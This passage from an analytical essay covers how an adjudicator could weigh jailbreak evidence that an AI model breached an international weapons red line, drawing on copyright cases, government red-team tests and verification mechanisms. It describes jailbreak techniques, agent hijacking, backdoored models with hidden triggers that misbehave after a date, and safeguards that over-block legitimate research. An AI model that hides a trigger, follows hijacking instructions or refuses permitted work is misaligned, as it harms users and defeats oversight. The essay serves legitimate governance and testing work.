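This argument strongly supports building models that withstand attack, but it gives weaker support for treating every successful attack as a breach. Carlini and colleagues also say that it is almost always possible to construct an input that makes any given trained neural network produce any given behavior. If so, the strict view would put almost every developer in breach. States could deliberately adopt such a rule by forbidding the outputs themselves, but they would gain nothing by calling it a rule about tendencies.

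The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a more selective version of the worst-case argument. He warns that powerful AI systems could quickly cause irreversible damage, so good average performance is not enough. But he distinguishes "benign" failures from "malign" ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, or serves an outside attacker. In a malign failure, it remains competent but works toward a goal that nobody intended. Christiano thinks eliminating every benign failure is neither necessary nor possible, and hopes to rule out only the malign ones.

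By that definition, all three exhibits show benign failures, because the model served State A's testers and pursued no goal of its own. "Benign" describes the cause of a failure, not the damage, and Christiano accepts that such failures can be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough. A working nerve agent recipe would be a clear example. Still, his argument does little to support State A's claim that a suffix reveals what the model tends to do.

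### The case for ordinary inputs

On the opposing view, a system has a tendency only relative to the situations it ordinarily meets. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* quotes a definition under which a chatbot that usually refuses has a propensity not to produce harmful content, even though it can produce such content when jailbroken. Similarly, people wouldn't say that someone who told one lie under torture has a tendency to lie.

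*PropensityBench* (2025) asks what a model would do if it had dangerous capabilities, separately from what it can do now, and argues that testing capability alone misses part of the risk. A model could have a harmful inclination now and gain the means to act on it later. The distinction can therefore count against a developer if its model is willing to help with weapons but can't yet do so.

This view's weakness is that somebody has to decide which inputs are ordinary. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, examines how 12 features of a model's environment affect its propensity for unauthorized behavior. Because a propensity can vary with the test conditions, State A and the laboratory could each choose conditions that suit them. They should agree on a mixture of inputs before any measurement. The mixture should include long conversations, and false claims of permission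 at the rate they appear in the logs. Excluding all users with bad intentions would make the model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

### A model with a hidden trigger

A hidden trigger, such as a saboteur's secret phrase that makes a model damage its user's work, is a problem for both views. An adjudicator who looked only at past conversations would clear the model. One who counted every input would find a breach, but would also find one in a model whose only fault was that a long search had found an input that made it fail.

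Unlike Exhibit A's suffix, the secret phrase works because a saboteur planted the model's response to it. The saboteur already knows the phrase and can send it at any time without a search, so its frequency in past conversations doesn't show how often the model will receive it. A tendency line should therefore cover inputs that the model is likely to receive in the future, including planted triggers.

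Some triggers could occur without anyone sending them. Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on realistic inputs from 2026 would show no failures, and a forecast based on them would be completely wrong from January 1, 2032. A tester who told the model that it was 2032 would be using an artificial input to reveal how the model would behave on real inputs from that year.

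To distinguish a planted trigger from a string that merely forces an output, the adjudicator can have someone run the same search on a copy of the model from before the suspected sabotage. If the search succeeds just as easily there, the string is not evidence that anyone planted a trigger. The adjudicator should also check whether the string works on new tasks and whether the model does more than the search was optimizing for. A short string cannot contain a long, coherent plan of sabotage, so most of such a plan must come from the model or the surrounding task.

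But the search may never find the trigger. Christiano gives the example of a model that behaves badly only when given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Candidate factors are easy to check by multiplying them, but hard to find. A tester could understand exactly how the model works and still be unable to write the input that exposes it. The model would pass every test, so even an adjudicator who counts every input would have no evidence of a breach. It would then misbehave once somebody factored the number.

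More testing time may not help much with less extreme cases either. In Christiano's hypothetical, finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds, so the 25th would take just over a year and the 30th about 34 years. Meanwhile, new situations would keep arising outside the laboratory.

One of his suggestions is to let testers change the model's internal calculations directly, so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors. Critics have pointed out that this could make a harmless model look dangerous. For example, a tester might take a part of the model that predicts how a hostile opponent would act and force it to control the model's own behavior. The tester might also simulate a condition that can never occur.

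An examiner might also find the model checking for the trigger while it handles ordinary inputs. Christiano reasons that a model can misbehave competently only by using abilities it developed in training, so in some sense it must have been checking for the trigger during training. He calls the argument extremely subtle, and finding the check depends on tools that can interpret a large model's calculations.

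### Text written by machines

What counts as ordinary input is also changing, because AI agents read web pages, emails, program logs and messages from other agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluates risks from agents that operate in real online communities such as Moltbook. An input that no person would type may be routine there. A log of several hundred conversations between agents has much the same format as a many-shot prompt, and an agent might read one just to summarize it for its user.

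Gibberish can also reach an agent without its user doing anything strange. Once somebody posts a working suffix, other programs can copy it, and the odds of 1 in 10^102 no longer apply. The user may be innocent, although the person who first found the string was not.

The adjudicator should therefore base the mixture of ordinary inputs on everything the accused model reads, not just what people type. If the laboratory sells the model only as a chatbot with no access to outside text, Exhibit A remains far from ordinary use. If it sells the same model as an agent that reads the open web, the laboratory should check how often such strings appear in the pages its agents retrieve, and whether they come with requests that the agents would act on.

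## How courts and government evaluators have treated coaxed outputs

Lawyers have argued in court about how far a prompt may stray from ordinary use, though their cases concerned newspaper articles, books and song lyrics, not weapons. Government evaluators have also had to decide how to interpret answers that their own testers coaxed out of chatbots. The courts and evaluators faced many of the same questions about evidence that red lines raise, although they were not applying red lines.

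### The New York Times and the "hacked" chatbot

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT. The complaint included more than a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing or closely summarizing Times articles, many of them collected in Exhibit J.

In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit and accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that the outputs took tens of thousands of attempts, that the prompts were deceptive, exploited a bug and violated its terms of use, and that the tester had to feed in parts of the articles they were trying to get. OpenAI added, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way." Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New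 York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

The complaints about the number of attempts and the pasted text matter more than the one about the terms of use. The number of attempts helps show how often an ordinary user would see such an output, and the pasted text helps show how much the model contributed. The terms of use are relevant to neither question. Almost anyone who tests a safeguard violates them, so a rule that excluded evidence on that ground would let developers avoid accountability through terms they wrote themselves.

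The New York Times' *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024) called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper said it had to prompt GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles because OpenAI does not disclose its training material. Both accounts could be true, since a simple prompt may need many attempts. But if someone enters the first 30 words of an article and the model continues with the next 300, those 300 words did not come from the prompt, however many attempts it took.

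Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motion in April 2025 and allowed the claim of contributory infringement, which here meant helping ChatGPT's users infringe copyright. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that he did so partly because of the example outputs, which ran to hundreds of pages from the Times alone. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes his reasoning that the examples, together with "widely publicized" infringement by users, made the claim plausible. At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so Stein did not decide whether the prompts were deceptive or whether ordinary users received similar outputs.

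That claim has since failed for a reason unrelated to prompting. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* limited when a company is liable for its customers' infringement, and the news publishers dropped their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by users. Stein permanently dismissed those claims in August 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

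### What the chat logs and the forced extractions showed

The argument about normal people returned in September 2026, this time with data. OpenAI asked Stein to rule without a trial that training on the articles was fair use, a defense in US copyright law that weighs factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports four kinds of evidence on how much text its models reproduce:

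| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim copies |
| OpenAI's expert asked about randomly chosen articles | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | No copies |
| OpenAI's expert used adversarial prompts | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' experts tried to force copying | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of works, and under 4.4% of the text of those works on average |

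The first result is a rate of 0.00012%. Its 95% Wilson interval is about 16 to 36 copies per 20 million conversations, so chance variation hardly matters. The number of conversations matters more, since the same rate would produce about 1,200 copies a day at a hypothetical one billion conversations a day. The longest copies the experts found were 29 and 43 words, and few readers would accept either as a substitute for a newspaper.

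The publishers dispute whether the sample is fair. The New York Times asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, arguing that the company had failed to preserve its output logs and had violated court orders (*NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*, 2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had already ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against verbatim copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An adjudicator trying to learn how an accused model behaves in ordinary use would face the same difficulty, because the developer holds the best evidence and may have deleted some of it. State A should therefore ask for the laboratory's logs to be preserved as soon as it makes its accusation.

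OpenAI describes its own adversarial prompts as "extreme techniques no ordinary user would conceive of", yet cites how little they extracted in its defense. The low yield is reasonable evidence about ordinary use, because if determined testers extract little, ordinary users will probably extract less. A successful attack, by contrast, would not show that ordinary users extract much. But a low yield, like any failed elicitation, is weak evidence about what a model contains.

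Stein has yet to rule on most of this. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers filed their opposition to the fair use arguments in October. The parties were still waiting for a decision on November 2, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers' own September motion for judgment on outputs targets only Microsoft for now, because they consider the issue premature against OpenAI until the court decides on sanctions (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*).

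The parties have also disputed access to the failed prompts. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Wang to order the newspaper to hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026)). In an earlier case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors submitted selected ChatGPT summaries of their books, and OpenAI requested all their tests, including those that did not support their claims. The court protected the undisclosed tests as lawyers' preparation for the case (Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026)).

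That protection makes sense in a lawsuit where each side can run its own tests and present the results it likes. It would be a poor rule for red lines, because an adjudicator needs to see State A's failed attempts as well as its successful ones.

### Kadrey v. Meta and the fifty-word limit

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the results of adversarial prompting helped the developer. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Experts' tests included prompts designed to make the models repeat their training data, but no test produced more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found that this was too little text to matter and ruled that Meta's copying was fair use.

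Chhabria accepted adversarial outputs as a measure of the most a user could get, and the measure favored Meta. He limited the decision to the thirteen authors and the evidence they had presented, which he considered thin. He thought authors with better evidence might win by showing that AI-generated text would flood the market for their work. The news publishers now make that argument against OpenAI, as PPC Land notes.

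A limit found by testing might be exceeded by a method the testers did not try. The limit may still be enough for fair use, which depends partly on the likely effect on a market, because a method that no expert has found is unlikely to cost an author many sales. It is much weaker support for a laboratory accused of breaching a red line on capability. The size of the limit would not reassure an adjudicator either, because fifty words are too few to replace a novel but could supply the one step that a novice weapon maker was missing.

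### Simple prompts in Munich

The Munich Regional Court had to decide who is responsible for an output when both a user and a developer contributed to it. GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, showed that very simple prompts made ChatGPT print the complete lyrics of well-known songs such as Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025). OpenAI argued that users were responsible because their prompts had produced the text.

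On November 11, 2025, the court held OpenAI responsible, reasoning that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had selected the training data, designed the models and was answerable for their memorization of the songs. It therefore found that the models, not the users, had determined the content of the lyrics. Hitz (2026), in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*, summarizes the consequence as operator liability when simple prompts produce full lyrics. The court granted most of GEMA's requests, including an injunction and damages, but rejected a claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people (PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025)).

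The simplicity of the prompts mattered because a user who supplies only a song's title is not a plausible source of its lyrics, which leaves the model. The ruling does not settle who would be responsible if the user had pasted in half the song, or had searched for a gibberish string that made the model complete the song. A laboratory could argue that the court's emphasis on simple prompts implies a different answer for complicated ones. But the court's other reasons, the choice of training data and the design of the model, would apply to any prompt.

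The court also held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. The prompt mattered to that claim only as a way to prove what was in the weights, so in principle a strange prompt could work as well as a simple one. Methods such as the adversarial compression ratio are designed for this kind of proof.

The same chamber took the idea further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the chamber held that a model copies a song if people can get the original back out, and compared the model to a compressed image or music file. A UK court had taken the opposite view of an image generator in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. Under the Munich judgment, published as LG München I (2026), Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation.

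The OpenAI judgment covers only nine songs and was not final when the court issued it. The European Audiovisual Observatory considered an appeal very likely, and as of January 2026, CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* still listed the November judgment as the latest step. An adjudicator can borrow the court's reasoning about who determined the content, but should not treat the judgment as settled German law.

### A known jailbreak as a yardstick for DeepSeek

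Government evaluators are freer than courts to choose their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. The report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluators downloaded the DeepSeek models' weights and ran them on their own servers.

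When government evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. In a separate test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment.

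The gap in the jailbreak test is so large that ordinary grading errors are unlikely to explain it. But it may partly reflect which developers had patched a known weakness, since they can train their models against a technique once it becomes common. As with Exhibit A, one known attack is not enough to rank the models' general resistance.

Running DeepSeek's weights directly also leaves out any filters on the company's own service. That is the right test for people who download the weights, but it may not be for customers of DeepSeek's app. A comparison with gpt-oss alone, whose weights are also public, would be fairer than one with US models that only their developers can run. The evaluators were not neutral between the US and China. The White House had directed the center to study Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.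 This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it gives an international adjudicator good reason to have someone else repeat the tests.

A ranking of models does not establish that any of them breached a red line, even if every figure is right. If the red line prohibited complying with any of the malicious requests, the US models, at 8%, would have crossed it too. A red line on safeguards would require deciding how much failure is acceptable, which the evaluators did not need to do to rank the models.

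### Covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and policy for Congress, came closer to testing a red line. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours.

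*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the design in more detail. GAO picked four of the most used platforms and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about damaging the electrical grid. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts from academic studies and organizations that work on security standards, and every platform resisted these. Then they improvised, adapting each message to the previous answer. They would stop once a platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without success.

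GAO reports that the platforms refused requests, deleted material and suspended accounts, but that its investigators got around these safeguards with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". The investigators then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. They defined a plan as viable if a person could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack was likely to succeed. They built no device and could not verify every step.

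This method would score very low on the Common Criteria scale. It scores 0 for time, because it took less than a day of work, and 1 for access, because it needed only an ordinary subscriber account. Even if the investigators were more skilled than the people they pretended to be, rating them as proficient would add only 3, for a total of 4. The tests are therefore strong evidence about safeguards. Testers should also go beyond prompts from published studies, because an evaluation limited to those prompts would have cleared all four platforms.

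GAO's tests are weaker evidence about how often the safeguards fail. GAO ran one test on each platform and stopped at the first success. One success in one test gives a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 100% for the success rate. GAO also gave different platforms different scenarios and did not reveal which result belonged to which platform, so nobody can use the tests to rank the companies or accuse one of them of a breach. According to Brinsa, the companies have since changed their products.

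OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses in the tests and told GAO that three (less than 1%) fell short of its current policy. GAO judged the conversation as a whole and found a viable plan. Both results can be true, because a plan can be spread over many answers that each look acceptable, and three bad answers may be enough to produce one. An adjudicator who graded each reply separately could miss such a plan, so the record should group replies by conversation.

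GAO was concerned that the platforms assembled existing information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Under an exclusion like California's for public information, a laboratory could argue that its model had added nothing, and its accuser could answer that no other source had put the facts together. To decide between them, the adjudicator would want to compare people who attempted the same task with and without a chatbot.

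Before the tests, GAO had written in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. On the strict view, all four companies would be in breach.

### What carries over to a red line

The most useful precedent is the Munich case, in which the court asked who determined the content. That question does not depend on copyright law, and it applies as well to a red line on outputs or safeguards as to song lyrics. Exhibit C is the closest match because its claim of permission contains none of the chemistry in the output. Exhibit B is much less comparable until someone separates what the model added from what the 256 dialogues already contained.

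Proof is easier in copyright cases, however, because a judge can compare the output with the original and count matching words, whether or not the words are true. The New York Times could find matches with a text search, but State A may have no original to compare, so it needs chemists to judge whether the output is accurate.

Quantity also matters differently for copyright and for weapons. Copyright judges ask how much of a work the model reproduced and whether readers might use the output instead of buying the original, so a rare or partial copy may be harmless. With weapons, one complete answer to one person can be enough to cause harm. OpenAI's rate of 24 copies in 20 million conversations helps it argue that ChatGPT does not replace newspapers. The same rate of working nerve agent recipes would be alarming, though people could still dispute whether the model tended to give them.

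Fair use also lets a judge weigh a technology's public benefits against the harm to authors, and OpenAI relies heavily on this defense. A red line allows no such defense, so a laboratory can point to the benefits only when arguing about what the drafters meant to forbid.

Comparisons between products are relevant where a rule refers to what other developers achieve. The EU ban on systems that make intimate images without consent is such a rule, because its standard for safeguards depends partly on the state of the art. A fair version of the DeepSeek comparison would be direct evidence under a rule like this, but irrelevant to a red line on capability, since a model that can give a novice substantial help with a chemical weapon crosses that line even if every competitor's model is worse.

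## Reaching a finding and stating it

The adjudicator can now put the evidence together, and needs to make a separate finding for each exhibit. Each finding depends on which of the five kinds of red line applies.

Suppose the chemists have confirmed that all 6 successes in Exhibit A and all 12 in Exhibit C would substantially help a novice, and that none of the help was already in the input. State A's testers made one attempt per request through the ordinary interface, with the laboratory's filters on. Nobody has yet rerun Exhibit B without its chemistry examples. The laboratory offers the model only as a chatbot and first heard of the exhibits when State A accused it.

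### Findings on the three exhibits

The adjudicator can make one of four findings about each exhibit: it shows a breach, it shows a safeguard failure that the laboratory must correct, it needs more testing, or it has no bearing on the rule.

| | Capability | Tendency | Lack of safeguards | Output | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibit A (suffix) | **Breach shown:** 20 tokens cannot carry a synthesis route | **No bearing:** nobody sends such a string in ordinary use | **Safeguard failure to be corrected:** it rarely works, and the laboratory has had no chance to respond | **Breach shown:** a public model gave the help | **No bearing:** only State A's testers used it |
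| Exhibit B (many-shot prompt) | **More testing needed:** the examples may have supplied the chemistry | **More testing needed:** ordinary long conversations might have the same effect | **Safeguard failure to be corrected:** the model complied 41 times, whoever supplied the chemistry | **More testing needed:** the replies may only repeat the prompt | **No bearing:** only State A's testers used it |
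| Exhibit C (claim of permission) | **Breach shown:** one sentence cannot carry a synthesis route | **More testing needed:** the logs would show how often users make such claims | **Breach shown:** a lie that anyone might try worked 12 times | **Breach shown:** a public model gave the help | **No bearing:** only State A's testers used it |

Exhibit C helps State A's case the most, although it succeeds less often than Exhibit B. State A could withdraw Exhibit A, the optimized suffix, without losing a finding of breach under any of the five rules, because Exhibit C shows a breach under every rule that Exhibit A does.

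The laboratory gets a chance to correct Exhibit A but not Exhibit C. Even a careful developer can miss one search method among many, so it's reasonable to let the laboratory respond to Exhibit A. But false claims of permission, as in Exhibit C, are so common that a developer should test for them before release, and testing would have shown that about one in eight succeed.

The red line in the invented case forbids AI from giving substantial help, and the two sides disagree about whether that is a rule on outputs, safeguards or tendencies. Exhibit C shows a breach under both the output and safeguard readings, so the choice between those two affects only the findings on Exhibits A and B. The tendency reading is the most favorable to the laboratory, because State A has not yet proved any breach under it.

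### Facts that would change a finding

| Changed fact | Affected finding | New finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the accused model's weights | Exhibit A, safeguards | Breach shown, because the laboratory cannot correct copies that people already have |
| The laboratory had known of the attacks for six months and done nothing | Exhibits A and B, safeguards | Breach shown |
| The answers are wrong and would not help anyone | Exhibits A and C, capability and output | More testing needed, because other answers might be right |
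| The answers are wrong and would not help anyone | Exhibit C, safeguards | Safeguard failure to be corrected |
| Exhibit B still produces correct routes without its chemistry examples | Exhibit B, capability, safeguards and output | Breach shown |
| State A's testers used an interface without the laboratory's filters | Exhibits A and C, output; all three, safeguards | More testing needed on the product that users meet |
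| The model also reads web pages as an agent, and somebody has posted the suffix online | Exhibit A, tendency | More testing needed |
| Another user entered the suffix and received a working route | Exhibit A, harmful use | Breach shown, by that user |

The change for open-weight models is the hardest to defend. It would make a rule on safeguards almost as strict as a rule on capability for anyone who publishes a model, because attackers can use the weights to search for adversarial inputs and nobody can patch the weaknesses they find. A developer could then comply only by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Drafters who want to protect open-weight development should write an exemption into the rule, because an adjudicator can't fairly invent one afterward.

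### Counting everything and counting nothing

An adjudicator can go wrong by counting every optimized input as proof of a breach, or by counting none. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. If an unlimited search breaks 99% of the careful developers' models and all of the careless ones', then the chance that a developer whose model breaks is careless is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3%

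That's almost exactly what the adjudicator would have guessed without any test. But if a simple lie breaks 10% of the careful developers' models and 80% of the careless ones', the chance that a broken model came from a careless developer is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. These figures are invented, but they show why a finding based on attacks that take little effort can separate good conduct from bad, which a finding based on unlimited attacks cannot do.

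The US government came close to treating one jailbreak as decisive in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports the company's objection that competitors' models such as GPT-5.5 had the same flaw. Anthropic also warned that applying such a standard broadly could "essentially halt" new frontier models, according to *Anthropic Pulls Claude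 Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* (Reed, 2026).

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the jailbreak down. Poireault (2026) adds in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the Amazon researchers who found it had also obtained an exploit in one case. The order was an export control, not a finding that anyone had crossed a red line.

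Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. The models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who favors strictness could fairly say the pressure worked, but Poireault also reports that Anthropic admitted the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

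Blocking too much also causes problems in biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer that could lose its product over any jailbreak would have a strong reason to keep such blocks, even if nearly everyone they stopped was doing legitimate research.

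The same drawbacks of safeguards explain why it would be a mistake never to count outputs from optimized inputs as breaches. Safeguards annoy customers, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. If no jailbreak could put a developer in breach, a competitor could attract those customers by blocking less. When somebody then used a jailbreak to obtain a recipe, the competitor would blame the attacker, and the adjudicator would have to find no breach.

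### Keeping people willing to test

A rule that penalizes developers for test results gives them a reason not to test. If each recorded failure counts as a breach, a laboratory that runs 10,000 attacks on its own model and records 300 failures has committed 300 breaches, while a laboratory that has an equally weak model but runs no attacks has committed none. California's exclusion for deception evaluations avoids this problem.

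The adjudicator can avoid this by giving a developer that finds and reports a failure time to fix it, and counting the failure as a breach only if that time runs out without a fix. The developer should be protected for making the report but remain responsible for the flaw. Otherwise it could report every known weakness on the day of release and become immune to all of them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside researchers may avoid safety tests because a company could suspend their accounts or take legal action. They propose safe harbors that would protect testers from both if the testers disclose their rules of engagement, report flaws responsibly, and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this protection in their terms of use without waiting for legislation. Brundage and colleagues warn against blanket immunity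 because it could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for some harms. The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent only partly protects testers, because its recital on red-teaming covers only child sexual abuse material.

State A's conduct matters more than its motive in deciding whether its testers deserve a safe harbor, although its interest in winning the case makes it an awkward candidate. The testers deserve protection if State A told the laboratory about the exhibits before publishing anything and handed over the failed attempts along with the successes, but not if it posted the suffix online to strengthen its case.

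A period for correction could let a developer release a weak model, wait for other people to find the flaws, and fix each one just before the deadline without consequence. Developers should therefore get no such period for attacks that needed few resources, were effective and were publicly known when the model was released, as with Exhibit C. For other attacks, Anthropic's models returned 19 days after their suspension, which suggests that a developer under enough pressure can build and deploy a new safeguard within a month.

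### What inspectors could see

State A needs only an account to try the exhibits on a hosted model, so outputs are easier to check than many things an AI agreement might restrict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides such agreements into rules, an institution that enforces them and technical mechanisms, and concentrates on mechanisms that govern hardware, such as chip tracking. Accounting for every chip in State B would not tell an inspector whether the model at issue outputs recipes.

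The adjudicator needs the laboratory's help to establish other facts, including whether the model is still the version State A tested, how often ordinary users receive forbidden replies, and when the laboratory's staff learned of an attack. State B may reasonably refuse to hand over the weights, because State A could copy them and run the model without filters.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways to check a model's identity without taking the weights away. Inspectors could repeat earlier tests through the public interface and see whether the model performs similarly. Secure hardware could hash the weights during a test and again during deployment, so that inspectors could compare the hashes without seeing the model. Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take one to four years to develop, and they were unsure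 whether existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. Inspectors could also watch the laboratory's staff run the exhibits, which requires little new technology but gives inspectors access that the laboratory may consider a security risk.

The two sides may also disagree about whether the model ever gave a particular reply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six reasons why rerunning an input can produce a different output, and a way to eliminate each. One is that some models process many users' requests in a batch and route each request through different parts of the network depending on what else is in the batch. To reproduce the reply exactly, the inspectors would have to rerun the whole batch, which on a public service would include other customers' messages. Another is rounding, since a computer that adds the same numbers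 in a different order can get a slightly different total. The parties could remove this difference by using whole-number arithmetic.

These methods work only if the laboratory recorded the random seeds and other settings when State A ran its tests. An agreement should therefore require developers to keep such records before anyone makes an accusation. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. To protect privacy, the laboratory could give inspectors only hashes of its conversations. The inspectors would pick some at random without knowing what they contained, and the laboratory would keep those conversations for later examination. These conversations could provide the sample of ordinary use that the tendency column lacks, although some companies let customers opt out of data storage.

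Interviews and whistleblowers are the most practical way to find out what the laboratory knew and when. Scher and Thiergart think both could be ready in under a year, and suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives informants no protection against retaliation by their own governments. That draft agreement also relies on satellite imagery and other remote sensing, which could help find a data center but not establish what a chatbot told a user.

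The same document includes treaty wording that lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, to resolve questions about possible non-compliance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), states could carry out physical inspections now, but inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they provide, and consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. An inspector who visits State B today therefore couldn't be sure that the laboratory hadn't swapped in a safer model for the visit.

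Baker and colleagues describe two possible responses if State B refuses every form of access. The agreement could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or it could make the refusal a separate procedural violation. A general presumption would be dangerous here, because a hostile state could accuse a laboratory and then demand its weights as a condition of clearing it. It would be fairer to decide only the disputed fact against the laboratory, and only if the laboratory has refused a safe way to check that fact. For example, if the laboratory insists that State A tested a different version but won't allow a comparison of hashes, the adjudicator can accept State A's record of the version, though the refusal would still not prove that the model contains the chemistry knowledge.

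When the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would escalate gradually, first requesting clarification, then opening a focused investigation, and then making more intrusive checks. They also mention precautionary pauses, in which a suspected violator turns off some or all of its AI chips, as an emergency measure with a potentially high economic cost. A finding of "more testing needed" should normally lead to the milder steps. Further testing may still leave some questions open. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations could not assess what a model tends to do when its developer might be cheating. Newer search methods find more failures on natural prompts, but they don't solve the problem of a laboratory presenting the wrong model.

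Even a well-supported finding may have little effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that agreements have been hard to enforce during geopolitical tensions, even those with established inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

### Writing the finding

A finding that merely says "the model breached the red line" invites people to read too much into it. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, their level of assurance, their conclusions and reasoning, and anything the auditors could not examine, including where the company denied access. They would also let the company correct factual errors before the report is final and put its objections on record. For Exhibit C, an adjudicator who read the red line as a rule on safeguards might write:

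> The laboratory breached the red line by offering this version of the model without adequate safeguards. With its ordinary filters on, the model gave substantial help on 12 of 100 held-out requests (95% interval: 7.0% to 19.8%) when given a false claim of permission. Anyone with an account could have made this claim. The laboratory did not provide the weights or logs, and we make no finding about how often ordinary users receive such help.

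The finding should also include a date and a model version, because a later update can make it a poor description of the current product without undoing the breach.

### A model clause

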